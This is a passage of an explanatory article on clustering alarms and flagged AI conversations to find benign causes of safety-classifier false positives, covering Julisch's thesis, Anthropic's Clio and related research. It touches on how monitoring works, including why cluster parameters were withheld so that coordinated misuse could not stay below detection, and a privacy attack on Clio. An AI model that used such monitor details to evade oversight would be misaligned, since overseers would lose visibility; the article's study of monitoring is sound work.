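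The task is then to find the least heterogeneous cluster of at least three alarms. A cluster's description must have a 1 for every point that its alarms touch. Each alarm already has two of these, so the heterogeneity is the number of points touched minus two. Three lines that form a triangle touch three points, so their heterogeneity is 1. Any other three lines touch at least four points, so their heterogeneity is at least 2. A program that always found the best cluster would therefore find a triangle if there was one. The same translation works for larger groups of k points that are all joined to each other, with a minimum cluster size of k(k − 1)/2, the number of lines needed to join them.

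Julisch therefore used a heuristic, which usually finds good clusters but isn't guaranteed to find the best one. On a 700 MHz computer, it processed 84 of his 192 logs in under two minutes each, and only 22 took more than nine minutes.

### How 5% noise blurs the main pattern

The heuristic adapts attribute-oriented induction, a technique for condensing large database tables. In the classic version, the user limits how many different values each column may contain. While a column exceeds its limit, the program replaces every value in it with the more general concept one level up in a hierarchy. The program merges rows that become identical and adds up their counts.

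Julisch demonstrates the weakness of this technique on a small made-up log with only two attributes.

| Source | Destination | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Web server 1 | Firewall 1 | 1,000 |
| Web server 1 | 26 different internet machines | 26 |
| 26 different internet machines | Firewall 1 | 26 |

Each column contains 27 different values, and the limit is 10, so the program generalises both columns. Web server 1 becomes "web server", firewall 1 becomes "firewall", and each internet machine becomes its local network. Every internet machine is on a different local network, so each column still has 27 values. The program generalises both columns again, which leaves only "public-facing network" and "internet".

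The main pattern is now "public-facing network to public-facing network, 1,000 alarms", which doesn't show an operator which machine to inspect. The 1,000 alarms were identical and needed no generalisation. They were generalised because of the other 52 alarms, about 5% of the log. The stopping rule counts distinct values and ignores how many alarms have each one. Real logs contain many such scattered alarms, so Julisch made three changes.

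He replaced the limit on values with a minimum cluster size. As soon as a row represents at least that many alarms, the program reports the row and removes it from the table. With a minimum of 20, it reports the 1,000 identical alarms before generalising anything.

He also changed how the program chooses a column to generalise. It counts how many alarms share the most common value in each column and picks the column with the lowest count, because no row can reach 20 alarms until every column has a value that at least 20 alarms share. Among the remaining 52 alarms, web server 1 is the source of 26 and firewall 1 is the destination of 26, so the columns tie. If the program picks the source column, all 26 outside sources become "internet" after two rounds, and it reports "internet to firewall 1, 26 alarms".

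Those two rounds have also turned web server 1 into "public-facing network" in the 26 remaining rows. If the program continued, it would report "public-facing network to internet" without identifying the server. Julisch's last change undoes all generalisations in the remaining rows after each report. Web server 1 is then again the source of all 26 alarms, each with a different destination. The program picks the destination column, generalises it twice and reports "web server 1 to internet".

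| Alarms | Classic version | Julisch's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Public-facing network to public-facing network | Web server 1 to firewall 1 |
| 26 | Public-facing network to internet | Web server 1 to internet |
| 26 | Internet to public-facing network | Internet to firewall 1 |

The operator still has to choose the minimum cluster size, and setting it too high blurs separate causes together again. With a minimum of 30, neither group of 26 would qualify, so the program would keep merging until it produced "any address to any address, 52 alarms", which is useless. A very low minimum splits one cause across many small clusters.

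To make the result less sensitive to the chosen minimum, Julisch's program also tries values a few per cent above and below it. If all three values produce the same cluster, the program accepts that cluster. Otherwise it lowers the minimum slightly and tries again. To avoid mixing alarms with different causes, Julisch had the program lower the minimum rather than raise it.

### What the attributes could be for AI conversations

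The same procedure could run on flags from a classifier that monitors conversations with an AI model. The hierarchies below are untested illustrations.

| Attribute | Levels, from specific to general |
|---|---|
| Rule category | Never generalised |
| Account | Account, customer organisation, type of customer, any |
| Application | Exact system prompt, application, kind of application (such as game or security course), any |
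| Language | Language, any |
| Flagged text | User's input or model's output, either |
| Triggering passage | Frequent phrase, any text |
| Score | Narrow range, wide range, any |
| Time | Hour, working hours or evenings and weekends, any |

Suppose a detective game sets off 3,000 false flags across 2,500 players and four languages. A list of the most-flagged accounts wouldn't reveal the problem, because the players average just over one flag each. The clustering program could replace the specific accounts and languages with "any" and report "violence rule, this game's system prompt, model's output, any account, any language, 3,000 flags". An operator would then look at the system prompt first, and might find that it asks the model to narrate murders.

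The rule category stays fixed because Julisch never let his program generalise the alarm type. He found that clusters were easier to understand when each contained only one type. The operator could also give the application a high weight and the account a low one, so that the program generalises the account first.

The triggering passage would be the weakest attribute for grouping because the same request can be worded in many ways, whereas a network address has a definite place in a network. "How do I kill a process?" and "Make this frozen program stop" may share no frequent phrase, so the program could group them only under "any text", where they would be no more similar to each other than to a threat.

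### Thirteen clusters in a log of 156,380 alarms

Julisch's most detailed example is a log from April 2001, recorded at a large commercial site. The thirteen largest clusters covered 95% of its 156,380 alarms. They belonged to six types of alarm:

| Type of alarm | Clusters | Alarms | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to view a web page's source code | 3 | 126,153 | Web addresses with an encoded dot |
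| Request for information about a file server | 2 | 10,620 | File-transfer programs that routinely ask for it |
| Attack using fragmented traffic | 2 | 8,289 | A router that splits traffic on its way to the firewalls |
| Scan of many machines | 3 | 1,642 | Firewalls passing on many users' requests at once |
| Fragmented control messages | 2 | 1,534 | Possibly a quirk of certain modems |
| Unknown protocol | 1 | 861 | Unconfirmed, but Julisch suspected a hidden communication channel |

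The top three clusters made up about 81% of the log. All three contained the same alarm, which fired whenever a web address contained "%2E", an encoded dot. Two of the company's web servers offered a search engine that put "%2E" in all its result links, so visitors set off an alarm when they clicked on a result. These clicks produced two clusters of about 54,000 alarms each, one per server. The third cluster, with 17,830 alarms, came from people inside the company visiting outside websites with "%2E" in their addresses.

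The three clusters have the same trigger but need different repairs. The company could stop the alarms in the two larger clusters by changing its own search engine. It had no control over other people's websites, so the alarms from its staff would continue until somebody changed the detection rule or added an exception. Under the older definition of a root cause, as something the operator can fix, the three clusters have two root causes.

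The clusters only suggested these explanations. To confirm them, Julisch needed the original alarms, knowledge of the network and some security expertise. For the modems and the unknown protocol, even the individual alarms didn't contain enough information to determine whether the explanations were correct.

The thesis is also slightly inconsistent about which monitor produced the log. Julisch attributes the log to a monitor that, according to his table, never recorded more than 43,773 alarms in a month. He may have given the wrong monitor number, but that mistake wouldn't affect the clusters.

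### What the 192 logs show

Julisch ran the program on all 192 logs. On average, it produced 18 clusters per log, which together covered 90% of the alarms. Coverage was above 90% in 110 of the logs. These results are his main evidence that a few causes produce most alarms.

The coverage figure depends heavily on the program's settings, which makes it less impressive. By default, Julisch set the minimum cluster size to a tenth of the alarms still in the table. Eighteen clusters that each remove a tenth of what remains will cover 85% of any log, since 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85. This calculation does not apply exactly, because the robustness procedure could lower the minimum and Julisch sometimes set it by hand. But an average near 90% would not be surprising even if the clusters were meaningless.

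The stronger evidence is that the descriptions were specific enough to use. If a log had no real patterns, a program forced to find large clusters would tend to return descriptions like "any address to any address". Julisch reviewed the results for every log and, where a description was too vague, repeated the clustering with a different minimum cluster size. He then analysed the root causes of alarms in 48 of the logs, which came from four monitors in different kinds of network. Interpreting the clusters took one to two hours per log. Colleagues independently analysed ten of the 48 logs and reached consistent conclusions. Julisch acknowledged that these experiments depended on his own judgement, and estimated that documenting them fully would have added 100 pages to the thesis.

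### One cluster may have several causes

Julisch's conclusion that the 18 clusters have "at most 18 causes" depends on his assumption that all the alarms in a cluster share one cause. He concedes that this assumption may seem strong. It also fits poorly with his own argument that nobody can establish from a log alone whether two alarms have the same cause.

Splitting one cause across several clusters doesn't threaten his conclusion, because it makes the number of causes look too high, as when the search engine produced two clusters. The problem is clusters that mix several causes. If the cluster "fragmented traffic from this server" covers both a faulty server and a faulty router, the count is too low, and repairing the server will stop only some of the alarms. Grouping by address makes such mixing more likely, because many machines can share one address behind a firewall, and internet providers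 often assign the same address to different customers at different times.

A few misplaced alarms usually matter little, because the analyst normally reads the cluster's description and not the alarms behind it. If 50 unrelated alarms end up in a cluster of 50,000 without changing its description, the analyst will reach the same diagnosis. The danger is greater when two large causes fit the same description. Julisch partly guarded against this by discarding clusters that did not reappear in overlapping samples of the log, and by letting the analyst open up a cluster to see its parts. However, a cluster that reappears across samples can still have two causes.

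In these logs, a person could read about 18 lines instead of tens or hundreds of thousands of alarms, and in the 48 logs that Julisch analysed further, those lines usually led to plausible causes. This evidence does not establish that 18 causes explain 90% of alarms.

### What other methods need and return

Clustering ignores the order in which alarms arrive. Episode rules use that order, drawing on a time-ordered log to produce statements such as "half of all failed logins are followed within 30 seconds by a guest login". Researchers had used them successfully on telephone and computer network faults. Julisch tried them on his own data and found some useful patterns, including the sequence of alarms that one attack tool set off against each target. But most of the rules were redundant or hard to interpret, and they led him to the causes of only 1–5% of alarms.

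The alarms varied too little for their sequences to be informative. Julisch found that 96% of the source addresses at one of the monitors triggered only one type of alarm during the year, so most episode rules just said that an alarm was followed by another of the same type. He suggested looking more closely at addresses that trigger many types of alarm, since attackers often try one technique after another, although someone who only guesses passwords would trigger alarms as uniform as those from a faulty server. Conversations with an AI model may be more varied, so episode rules could work better on them.

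Alarm correlation systems group alarms as they arrive. Julisch describes one that groups alarms with the same source, destination or general class, and raises a new alarm if a group grows too fast. This suits an operator who needs to react to an attack. But a real-time system can't wait several weeks to detect that a group of alarms occurs only on Saturdays, when the company makes its backups.

Giacinto and Roli (2006), in *Alarm clustering for intrusion detection systems in computer networks*, also focused on attacks. Their method combines alarms from several detection systems into a single description of each attack. It has to allow for systems describing the same attack differently and for one description fitting several kinds of attack. They report that this greatly reduced the number of alarms an administrator sees. The shorter list of attacks is useful, but it doesn't identify a faulty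 server or a badly written rule.

*Intrusion detection alarms reduction using root cause analysis and clustering* (Al-Mamory and Zhang, 2009) describes the method closest to Julisch's. The method also turns each cluster into a generalised alarm, which an analyst uses to write a filter. Alarms fell by an average of about 74% across three datasets. Because this figure measures the drop in alarms, it can't be compared with Julisch's 90% coverage, and it doesn't show that the analyst found the right causes.

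All the methods that return generalised alarms need somebody to supply the hierarchies. Silva, Dell'Amico and colleagues at the security company Symantec tried to avoid this work in *Hierarchical Incident Clustering for Security Operation Centers* (2018). They group incidents instead of single alarms. An incident is a collection of security events on one machine on one day. The program represents it by how often each kind of event occurred relative to that event's average, so failed logins count for little unless there are unusually many of them.

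The distance between two incidents depends on how much these counts overlap. The program takes the smaller of the two values for each kind of event and adds them up, does the same with the larger values, and subtracts the ratio of the two sums from 1:

distance = 1 − (sum of smaller values) / (sum of larger values)

Suppose one incident has values of 2 for malware warnings and 1 for failed logins, and another has 2 for malware warnings and 1 for blocked connections. Across the three event types, the smaller values add up to 2 and the larger values to 4, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Identical incidents have a distance of 0, and incidents with no events in common have a distance of 1.

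The program forms clusters where many incidents lie close together and leaves isolated ones unclustered. Silva and colleagues considered this essential because a rare incident unlike any other may be the work of a skilled attacker. Julisch's program can also leave alarms unclustered, but only after trying to generalise them into a cluster of the required size.

Symantec's program returns a tree, with small clusters of very similar incidents inside larger, looser ones, and the analyst chooses the level at which to act. In one example, an analyst investigating a Trojan (malware that poses as harmless software) finds 16 similar incidents in one cluster and another ten in a neighbouring cluster because some of their events differ. The analyst sees from the network addresses, which the program did not use for clustering, that all 26 have the same root cause, and handles them together. A description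 like "web server 1 to firewall 1" would have contained this clue, so an operator who avoids building hierarchies has more interpreting to do later.

The evidence for the Symantec tool is thin because the paper demonstrates the tool but doesn't evaluate it. In one organisation's data, analysts had acted on most of the incidents in some clusters, while most of the incidents in others had expired without a response. The largest cluster that analysts consistently ignored contained mainly incidents labelled "Suspicious Traffic". Silva and colleagues suggest that analysts may not have known what to do with such a vague category. An ignored cluster is a good place to look for a benign cause, but the lack of a response doesn't prove that the incidents were harmless.

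More recent work hasn't closed this gap in the evidence. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for filtering, prioritising and grouping security alerts. It finds persistent weaknesses in how well the methods transfer between environments and in how researchers test them under working conditions, although Julisch's 25-year-old logs did come from live networks.

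## Grouping flagged conversations by meaning

Alarm clustering works less well on flagged conversations than on network logs because the classifier usually reacts to free text. Nobody could build a hierarchy of everything people write to an AI model. Matching words also fails, because people phrase the same request in different ways and use the same words for different purposes.

An alternative is to have a language model summarise each conversation and then group the summaries by meaning. The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (December 2024). They reported that it had found several groups of harmless conversations that the company's safety classifiers kept flagging.

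### From conversations to named clusters

A Clio analysis began with a question about each conversation, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" A small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, answered in at most two sentences. Its instructions were to leave out names and other identifying details and to assume neither good nor bad faith. Another model then turned each answer into an embedding, here a list of 768 numbers that represents the answer's meaning. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they share no words.

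Clio grouped these points with k-means, which divides points into a number of clusters, k, that the analyst chooses. The algorithm picks k starting centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Suppose four summaries lie at 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, and the starting centres are 1 and 2. The algorithm first puts 1 in a cluster by itself and 2, 9 and 10 in the other cluster, whose centre moves to 7. The point at 2 is now closer to the centre at 1, so it switches, and the algorithm settles on {1, 2} and {9, 10}. Each step reduces the total squared distance between the points and their centres, or leaves it unchanged:

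total = Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the position of summary i and cᵢ is the centre of its cluster. Like Julisch's heuristic, k-means usually finds a good grouping but can miss the best one, depending on where the centres start.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then named each cluster using 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 closest summaries from outside it. The outside summaries helped it choose a name that distinguished the cluster from its neighbours.

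Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio arranged them in a hierarchy. It split the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40 and had a model propose broader categories for each. The model then merged duplicate categories, assigned each cluster to the best-fitting one, and renamed the categories to match their contents. The number of clusters shrank by the same factor at each level, so a hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top would have a middle level of 100. Julisch's method needed a person to supply the hierarchies before clustering, whereas Clio built its hierarchy from the clusters it found.

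In one public example, a user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics chip while training a language model. The lowest cluster containing this conversation was about technical guidance on language models, the middle one was about machine learning, and the top one was "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". The top level helps with navigation but is far too vague for diagnosing false positives.

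Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. Summaries accounted for $45 of this because the small model had to read every conversation, while naming took only one request per cluster. At that rate, clustering the 50,895 flags in the example service would cost about $25. The estimate assumes conversations of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so long coding sessions would cost more.

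### What the question and the number of clusters change

The question determines which conversations are grouped together, because the program embeds the answer to it rather than the conversation. A question about the topic would group all requests for help with novels, while a question about prompting style could group accounts that use the same template.

A summary of a flagged conversation can hide the cause of a false flag if it answers the wrong question. A page of combat statistics from a game might be summarized as "the user asked for help with a game character", which leaves out the words that set off the classifier. The operator could instead ask which passage looks most like a rule violation and what purpose it serves.

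Rewording the input doesn't guarantee that the clusters will match the causes of the errors. *One note in three* (2026) examined errors by AI scribes, which draft medical notes. Before embedding the 618 error descriptions, the researchers put the phrase "Failure mode described in this analysis" in front of each one to steer the grouping towards the type of error and away from the medical topic. The clusters still grouped similar clinical situations together. In a typical cluster, only about 30% of the errors belonged to the same category in the researchers' scheme.

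The question should also allow the answer "nothing". Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model forced to judge every conversation will do so even without evidence. Asked about users' attitudes to running, it might label someone who wants book recommendations as disliking exercise. Similarly, if the operator asks what is wrong with each flagged conversation, the model will find something wrong with the harmless ones too. Anthropic recommends including an explicit "nothing notable" option.

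Choosing the number of clusters, k, involves the same trade-off as Julisch's minimum cluster size. If k is too low, requests for resume advice may share a cluster with attempts to track people down, and the cluster's flag rate won't be accurate for either group. If k is too high, the resume requests will be spread over several clusters, but an analyst can recognise these by their similar names and combine them. Tamkin and colleagues didn't publish their values of k, because attackers would then have known how much coordinated activity they could carry out before it formed its own cluster.

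### Leaving odd conversations out

K-means puts every conversation in a cluster, however badly it fits. Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN treat isolated conversations as noise and leave them unclustered, as Silva and colleagues' program did with unusual security incidents. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size, and the number of clusters follows from the data.

HDBSCAN can mark most of a text dataset as noise. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of coordinated activity on the social network X, ran it on 1.2 million posts, and 57.7% of them were marked as noise. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, the noise was 39.7% of comments and 49.9% of posts. Both studies then moved the leftover items into the nearest cluster, which undid the main advantage of the method. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* acknowledges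 that its labels describe only the dense core of each topic and that the forced assignments make the counts less reliable. *One note in three* left its noise unassigned, but that was only 55 of 618 errors.

Tamkin and colleagues preferred k-means because they found that conversations form a continuum with few clear gaps. This may also explain why HDBSCAN leaves so much text unclustered. An operator who uses HDBSCAN to look for false flags should treat the unclustered text as its own group and calculate its flag rate, since half of the false flags could be there.

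### How well Clio recovered known topics

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages, each on one of 20 broad topics. Clio summarised and clustered the chats, then assigned each cluster to one of the topics. It put 94% of the chats in the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language.

Accuracy fell to 84% on another 19,488 chats about harmful subjects. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness when generating and analysing the test chats. Flagged conversations are probably more like this harder set than like ordinary traffic.

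Reviewers checked clusters of real conversations and judged that about 3% of the members of an average cluster didn't clearly belong there. They also found 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Most of the mistakes were in summaries of long conversations on several topics, which left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones.

These tests show that Clio could sort chats into broad topics that were known in advance. None of them included a planted benign cause, such as a software template that sets off a classifier in chats on many different topics, so they don't measure how often the method would find one.

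### Comparing flag rates with a second opinion

In its safety study, Anthropic ran Clio on 500,000 random conversations from two weeks in late 2024. A model gave each conversation a concern score from 1 (completely harmless) to 5 (explicit threats or illegal activity). For each cluster, Tamkin and colleagues compared the average concern score with the share of conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged.

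The two measures had a correlation of r = 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Squaring this gives 0.50, so a straight line through the clusters accounts for about half of the variation in flag rates. But r doesn't measure how many flags are correct. It would have been the same if the classifiers had flagged ten times as many conversations in every cluster.

The disagreements were more useful. Clusters with many flags but low concern scores were possible false positives, and they included:

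- people asking for advice on their resumes and job applications
- programming questions that touched on security or networking
- combat statistics for creatures and characters in the game Dungeons & Dragons
- advice on choosing profile pictures and headshots

Clusters with high concern scores but few flags suggested false negatives. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of those in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

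*Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) applies a similar design to search engines. The researchers clustered query-document pairs, then added human and model relevance verdicts to see where the two diverged. Adding the verdicts after clustering keeps them from influencing the groups.

Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many false flags each harmless cluster produced, so their list shows what kinds of error occurred but not which to fix first.

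### Ranking clusters by excess flags

To choose what to fix first, an operator needs to know how many unexpected flags each cluster contributes:

excess flags = conversations in the cluster × (observed flag rate − expected flag rate)

The following figures are an illustration and don't come from a real service.

| Cluster | Conversations | Observed flags | Expected flags | Excess flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
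| Resume advice | 4,000 | 480 (12%) | 40 (1%) | 440 |
| Violent role-play | 300 | 120 (40%) | 105 (35%) | 15 |

Sorting the clusters by excess flags puts the resume cluster first. Sorting by flag rate would put the role-play cluster first, although its rate is close to what the operator would expect from its content.

The operator can estimate the expected rate from concern scores. Suppose that across the whole service, the classifier flags 0.4% of conversations with a score of 1 and 2% of those with a score of 2. If 2,500 of the resume conversations score 1 and the other 1,500 score 2, the operator would expect 10 + 30 = 40 flags, a rate of 1%.

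Unlike flag rates, excess flags can be added across clusters. If k-means had split the resume conversations into ten clusters with 44 excess flags each, the category above them would still show 440. But adding them can hide problems, because an over-flagged cluster and an under-flagged one in the same category cancel out, so the operator should check the lower levels too.

Small excesses may be due to chance. With 300 conversations and an expected flag rate of 35%, the number of flags has a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.35 × 0.65), or about 8. An excess of 15 is 1.8 standard deviations, and about 35 in every 1,000 clusters would exceed their expected count by that much by chance alone. The resume cluster's excess is about 70 standard deviations. Both calculations treat the conversations as independent, so an operator should check that the excess doesn't come from a single busy account.

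This ranking can't detect a fault that affects all topics equally. If the threshold is too low everywhere, the service-wide rates already include the extra false flags, so no cluster stands out and only an audit would reveal the problem.

### Searching for groups where the classifier errs

Clio formed its clusters without using the classifier's errors. Slice discovery, a method from machine learning research, searches for groups with unusually many errors. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding a group whose average error exceeds the whole population's by a set margin, and whose members are similar enough for a person to interpret the group. Without the similarity requirement, a list of all the errors would count as a perfect slice.

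*HiBug2* (2025) divides the methods into two families. Early methods, including Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) and Spotlight (d'Eon and colleagues, 2021), group failures by their embeddings, and then a person or a model describes each group. Newer methods label every item with attributes and then search for combinations with high error rates. They return descriptions such as "Russian, programming, mentions a password", which resemble Julisch's generalised alarms. These newer methods need an efficient search because there are so many combinations. Even with only 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 9,120 ways to choose three and fix their values.

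Much of this research deals with images, but some covers text. For example, *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Discern, which uses ordinary language to describe a text classifier's systematic errors.

Searching for groups with a high error rate works better among all harmless conversations than among flagged ones. In the example service, 98% of flags are false, so no group of flags can have an error rate much above average. Only 0.5% of harmless conversations get flagged, so a group in which the classifier flags 12% would stand out. A random sample of unflagged conversations for comparison needs almost no labelling, because 99.999% of them are harmless.

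*CB-SLICE* (2026) also distinguishes between kinds of failure. It uses a model that identifies readable concepts before classifying. Some slices come from misidentified concepts, such as a game weapon mistaken for a real one. In others, the model identifies every concept correctly but has rarely encountered the combination. Knowing which kind of failure occurred could help an operator decide what training examples to add, but the method requires training this extra model.

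Any search through thousands of groups will turn up some that look bad by chance. An operator can guard against this by searching one week's flags and checking the results on the next week's. A group that still looks bad in the second week may not reveal the cause. *FailureAtlas* (2025) points out that a fixed dataset covers some situations poorly and makes it hard to isolate the exact factor behind a failure. If nearly all the flagged game conversations contain both combat statistics and the word "kill", the operator can't tell from the logs which of the two matters, and somebody has to test them separately.

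### Contrasting the words

A simpler way to look for triggers is to compare the words in flagged and unflagged conversations. For each word, the analyst counts the conversations that contain it and compares the odds in the two groups. If the word appears in a of n₁ flagged conversations and b of n₂ unflagged ones, then:

odds ratio = [(a + ½) / (n₁ − a + ½)] / [(b + ½) / (n₂ − b + ½)]

The added halves prevent division by zero when a word never appears in one of the groups. The table shows made-up counts from 50,000 conversations of each kind.

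| Word | Flagged | Unflagged | Odds ratio | Standard errors above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kill" | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5.4 | 48 |
| "paladin" (a type of game character) | 600 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| A rare misspelling | 3 | 0 | 7.0 | 1.3 |

By odds ratio alone, the misspelling would rank above "kill", although it appears in only three conversations. The last column corrects for this by dividing the logarithm of the odds ratio by its standard error:

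standard error = √(1/(a + ½) + 1/(n₁ − a + ½) + 1/(b + ½) + 1/(n₂ − b + ½))

The words that stand out in flagged conversations depend on the comparison group. Against ordinary traffic, flagged conversations about a game would stand out for words like "paladin", which only identify the topic. Comparing them with unflagged conversations about the same game removes the topic and leaves the words that distinguish the flagged ones, perhaps "damage" or "attack". This partly makes up for what summaries leave out, so it works well to find the topic by clustering and then use the word comparison to get ideas for what to test within it.

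*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* used a related measure, c-TF-IDF, which gives high scores to words that are common in one cluster and uncommon overall. The researchers gave each cluster's top words and a sample text to a language model, which wrote the cluster's label. Using c-TF-IDF on flags would mean treating the flagged and unflagged conversations as two clusters.

Counting single words misses context and paraphrase. The analyst can count phrases too, but if a classifier reacts to the overall tone of a conversation, the conversations it flags may share no distinctive wording.

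### Mistakes that the grader shares with the classifier

Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the truth when they looked for classifier errors. They had checked it against human ratings of 200 conversations and found a rank correlation of 0.84, so the model and the reviewers ranked the conversations similarly. A score can correlate this well overall and still consistently overrate one topic.

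If the grader reacts to the personal details in resumes in the same way as the classifier, it would give resume conversations high concern scores. The expected flag rate would then rise towards 12%, and most of the 440 excess flags would disappear from the ranking. This is worse than random grader error because it hides the clusters where the classifier is most consistently wrong. Correcting the overall precision for grader error wouldn't reveal which clusters were hidden.

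*Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 conversations with a mental health chatbot, looked for shared errors of this kind among missed signs of suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Psychologists reviewed conversations that a language model had flagged and the safety classifier had not. This could not reveal cases that both had missed, so clinicians also reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing either verdict. If such a review finds no misses, they probably occur in fewer than 3/600, or 0.5%, of all conversations.

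For false positives, the equivalent is a blind review of randomly chosen conversations from clusters with both a high flag rate and a high concern score.

### Labels that sound worse than the conversations

In August 2026 guidance on reading the output of Clio (by then renamed Anthropic Insights), Anthropic warned that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". One cause is the prompt, which told the model to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Another is Claude's tendency to name a problem when asked to characterise harm. Claude could describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence".

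This bias is useful for finding misuse but harmful when looking for false positives, because an analyst who sees an alarming cluster name may assume the flags are correct and move on. To find false positives, the operator should rewrite the prompt to ask for neutral names and have someone read a random sample of each cluster's conversations, including some far from the centre.

Anthropic also cautions that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and that differences in cluster size may be due to chance. It estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, cover several topics, but each conversation goes into only one cluster. A conversation flagged for its combat statistics could therefore end up in a cluster about homework. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends asking a question with fixed answers and using open-ended clusters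 only for qualitative detail. If an operator suspects from a cluster that resumes are a problem, they can have a model check each flagged conversation for a request about the user's own resume, then count the conversations that contain one.

Cluster totals are more dependable for broad questions. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), an earlier study of Claude conversations, compared AI use across occupations and found that analysing clusters gave similar results to analysing individual conversations. The accuracy figures from 2024 also apply only to conversation topics. Anthropic says the 2024 study did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or users' emotions.

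### What others have published since

Open-source tools now let people outside Anthropic run this kind of analysis. *Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer* (Phylliida, 2025) presents a replication of Clio that works with models on the user's own computer, along with results for about 400,000 conversations. *Kura*, a library inspired by Clio, clusters chats to show developers what their users need. A company that cannot send its flagged conversations to an outside provider could use the local version, but it would have to repeat the accuracy tests because a smaller model may write worse summaries.

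*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) clustered posts that Bluesky's live moderation system had labelled. It found similar content under several labels, which could confuse moderators and users. Such overlap is a sign of unclear rules. The researchers agreed with 83.7% of the labels they checked, so false positives were a smaller problem there than in the example service, but the system caught only 22.2% of the harmful posts in a random sample.

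There is less evidence on whether Anthropic's discoveries led to lasting improvements. In *Clio* (2024), Anthropic said that Clio's findings were helping its classifiers stop flagging harmless content, but it gave no before-and-after figures. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports that users filed more than 30 complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in April 2026. They said a newer classifier was flagging security teaching materials and ordinary software development. The number of complaints can't show whether the false positive rate had risen, but security-related programming was evidently still causing false flags.

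### Who may read the conversations

Clio was designed to let analysts study usage without reading anyone's chats. The summarising model left out private details, and the program then discarded clusters with too few accounts or conversations. The model that named the clusters also left out private details, and a final model removed any cluster that still contained them. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

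For safety work at Anthropic, Tamkin and colleagues omitted the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff could trace results back to accounts. Staff needed this access to act against offenders, and investigating false flags requires some of it too. Requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster would hide a benign cause that affects a single customer, and nobody can use a cluster name alone to confirm that a flag is false.

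Outside researchers who later worked with Anthropic did not have such access. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 249,834 Claude conversations, they tried out their questions on 10,000 chats from WildChat, a public dataset. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions in the programme worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which is less casual. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

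Researchers disagree about how well Clio's privacy protections work. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and extracted medical histories from up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical on its live system, and says that privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the published clusters and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit assumed too weak an attacker. *Urania* (2025) instead offers a mathematical privacy guarantee, partly by releasing only keywords that several conversations share. Those keywords may reveal a topic such as resumes, but an operator would still need authorised reviewers to check whether the flags were wrong.

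## Common benign causes of false flags

A cluster shows an operator which flags belong together, but someone still has to work out why the classifier raised them. A catalogue of known causes speeds this up, though no such catalogue is complete. Julisch described how root causes arise but declined to classify them, because researchers could not agree on how to classify even attacks, which are only one type of root cause.

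According to one account, monitors that match known attack patterns raise so many alarms for three reasons. Some of their rules are underspecified, so harmless traffic can also match them. Others rely on guesses about intent, and some raise many alarms for a single event.

### Rules that test for too little

One underspecified rule fired on any web address that included "/exec/", a string associated with a flaw in a Cisco network switch. In 2001 nearly every address on Amazon's website included it, so one company's staff set off many alarms by shopping there. The rule about encoded dots in web addresses failed in the same way.

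This kind of cause appears in a log as the same type of alarm and the same string recurring across people who otherwise have nothing in common. The Amazon alarms would also have shared a destination.

Engineers write loose rules like these partly because precise patterns take longer to match, and a monitor has to keep up with the traffic. Loose patterns also catch variations of an attack. Sometimes the monitor lacks the information needed to tell an attack from harmless traffic, and sometimes the engineer makes a mistake, because accurate rules are hard to write. Much of this also applies to text classifiers. A company that screens every message needs a fast classifier, wants it to catch rewordings, and may give it only part of the conversation.

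### Rules that guess intent

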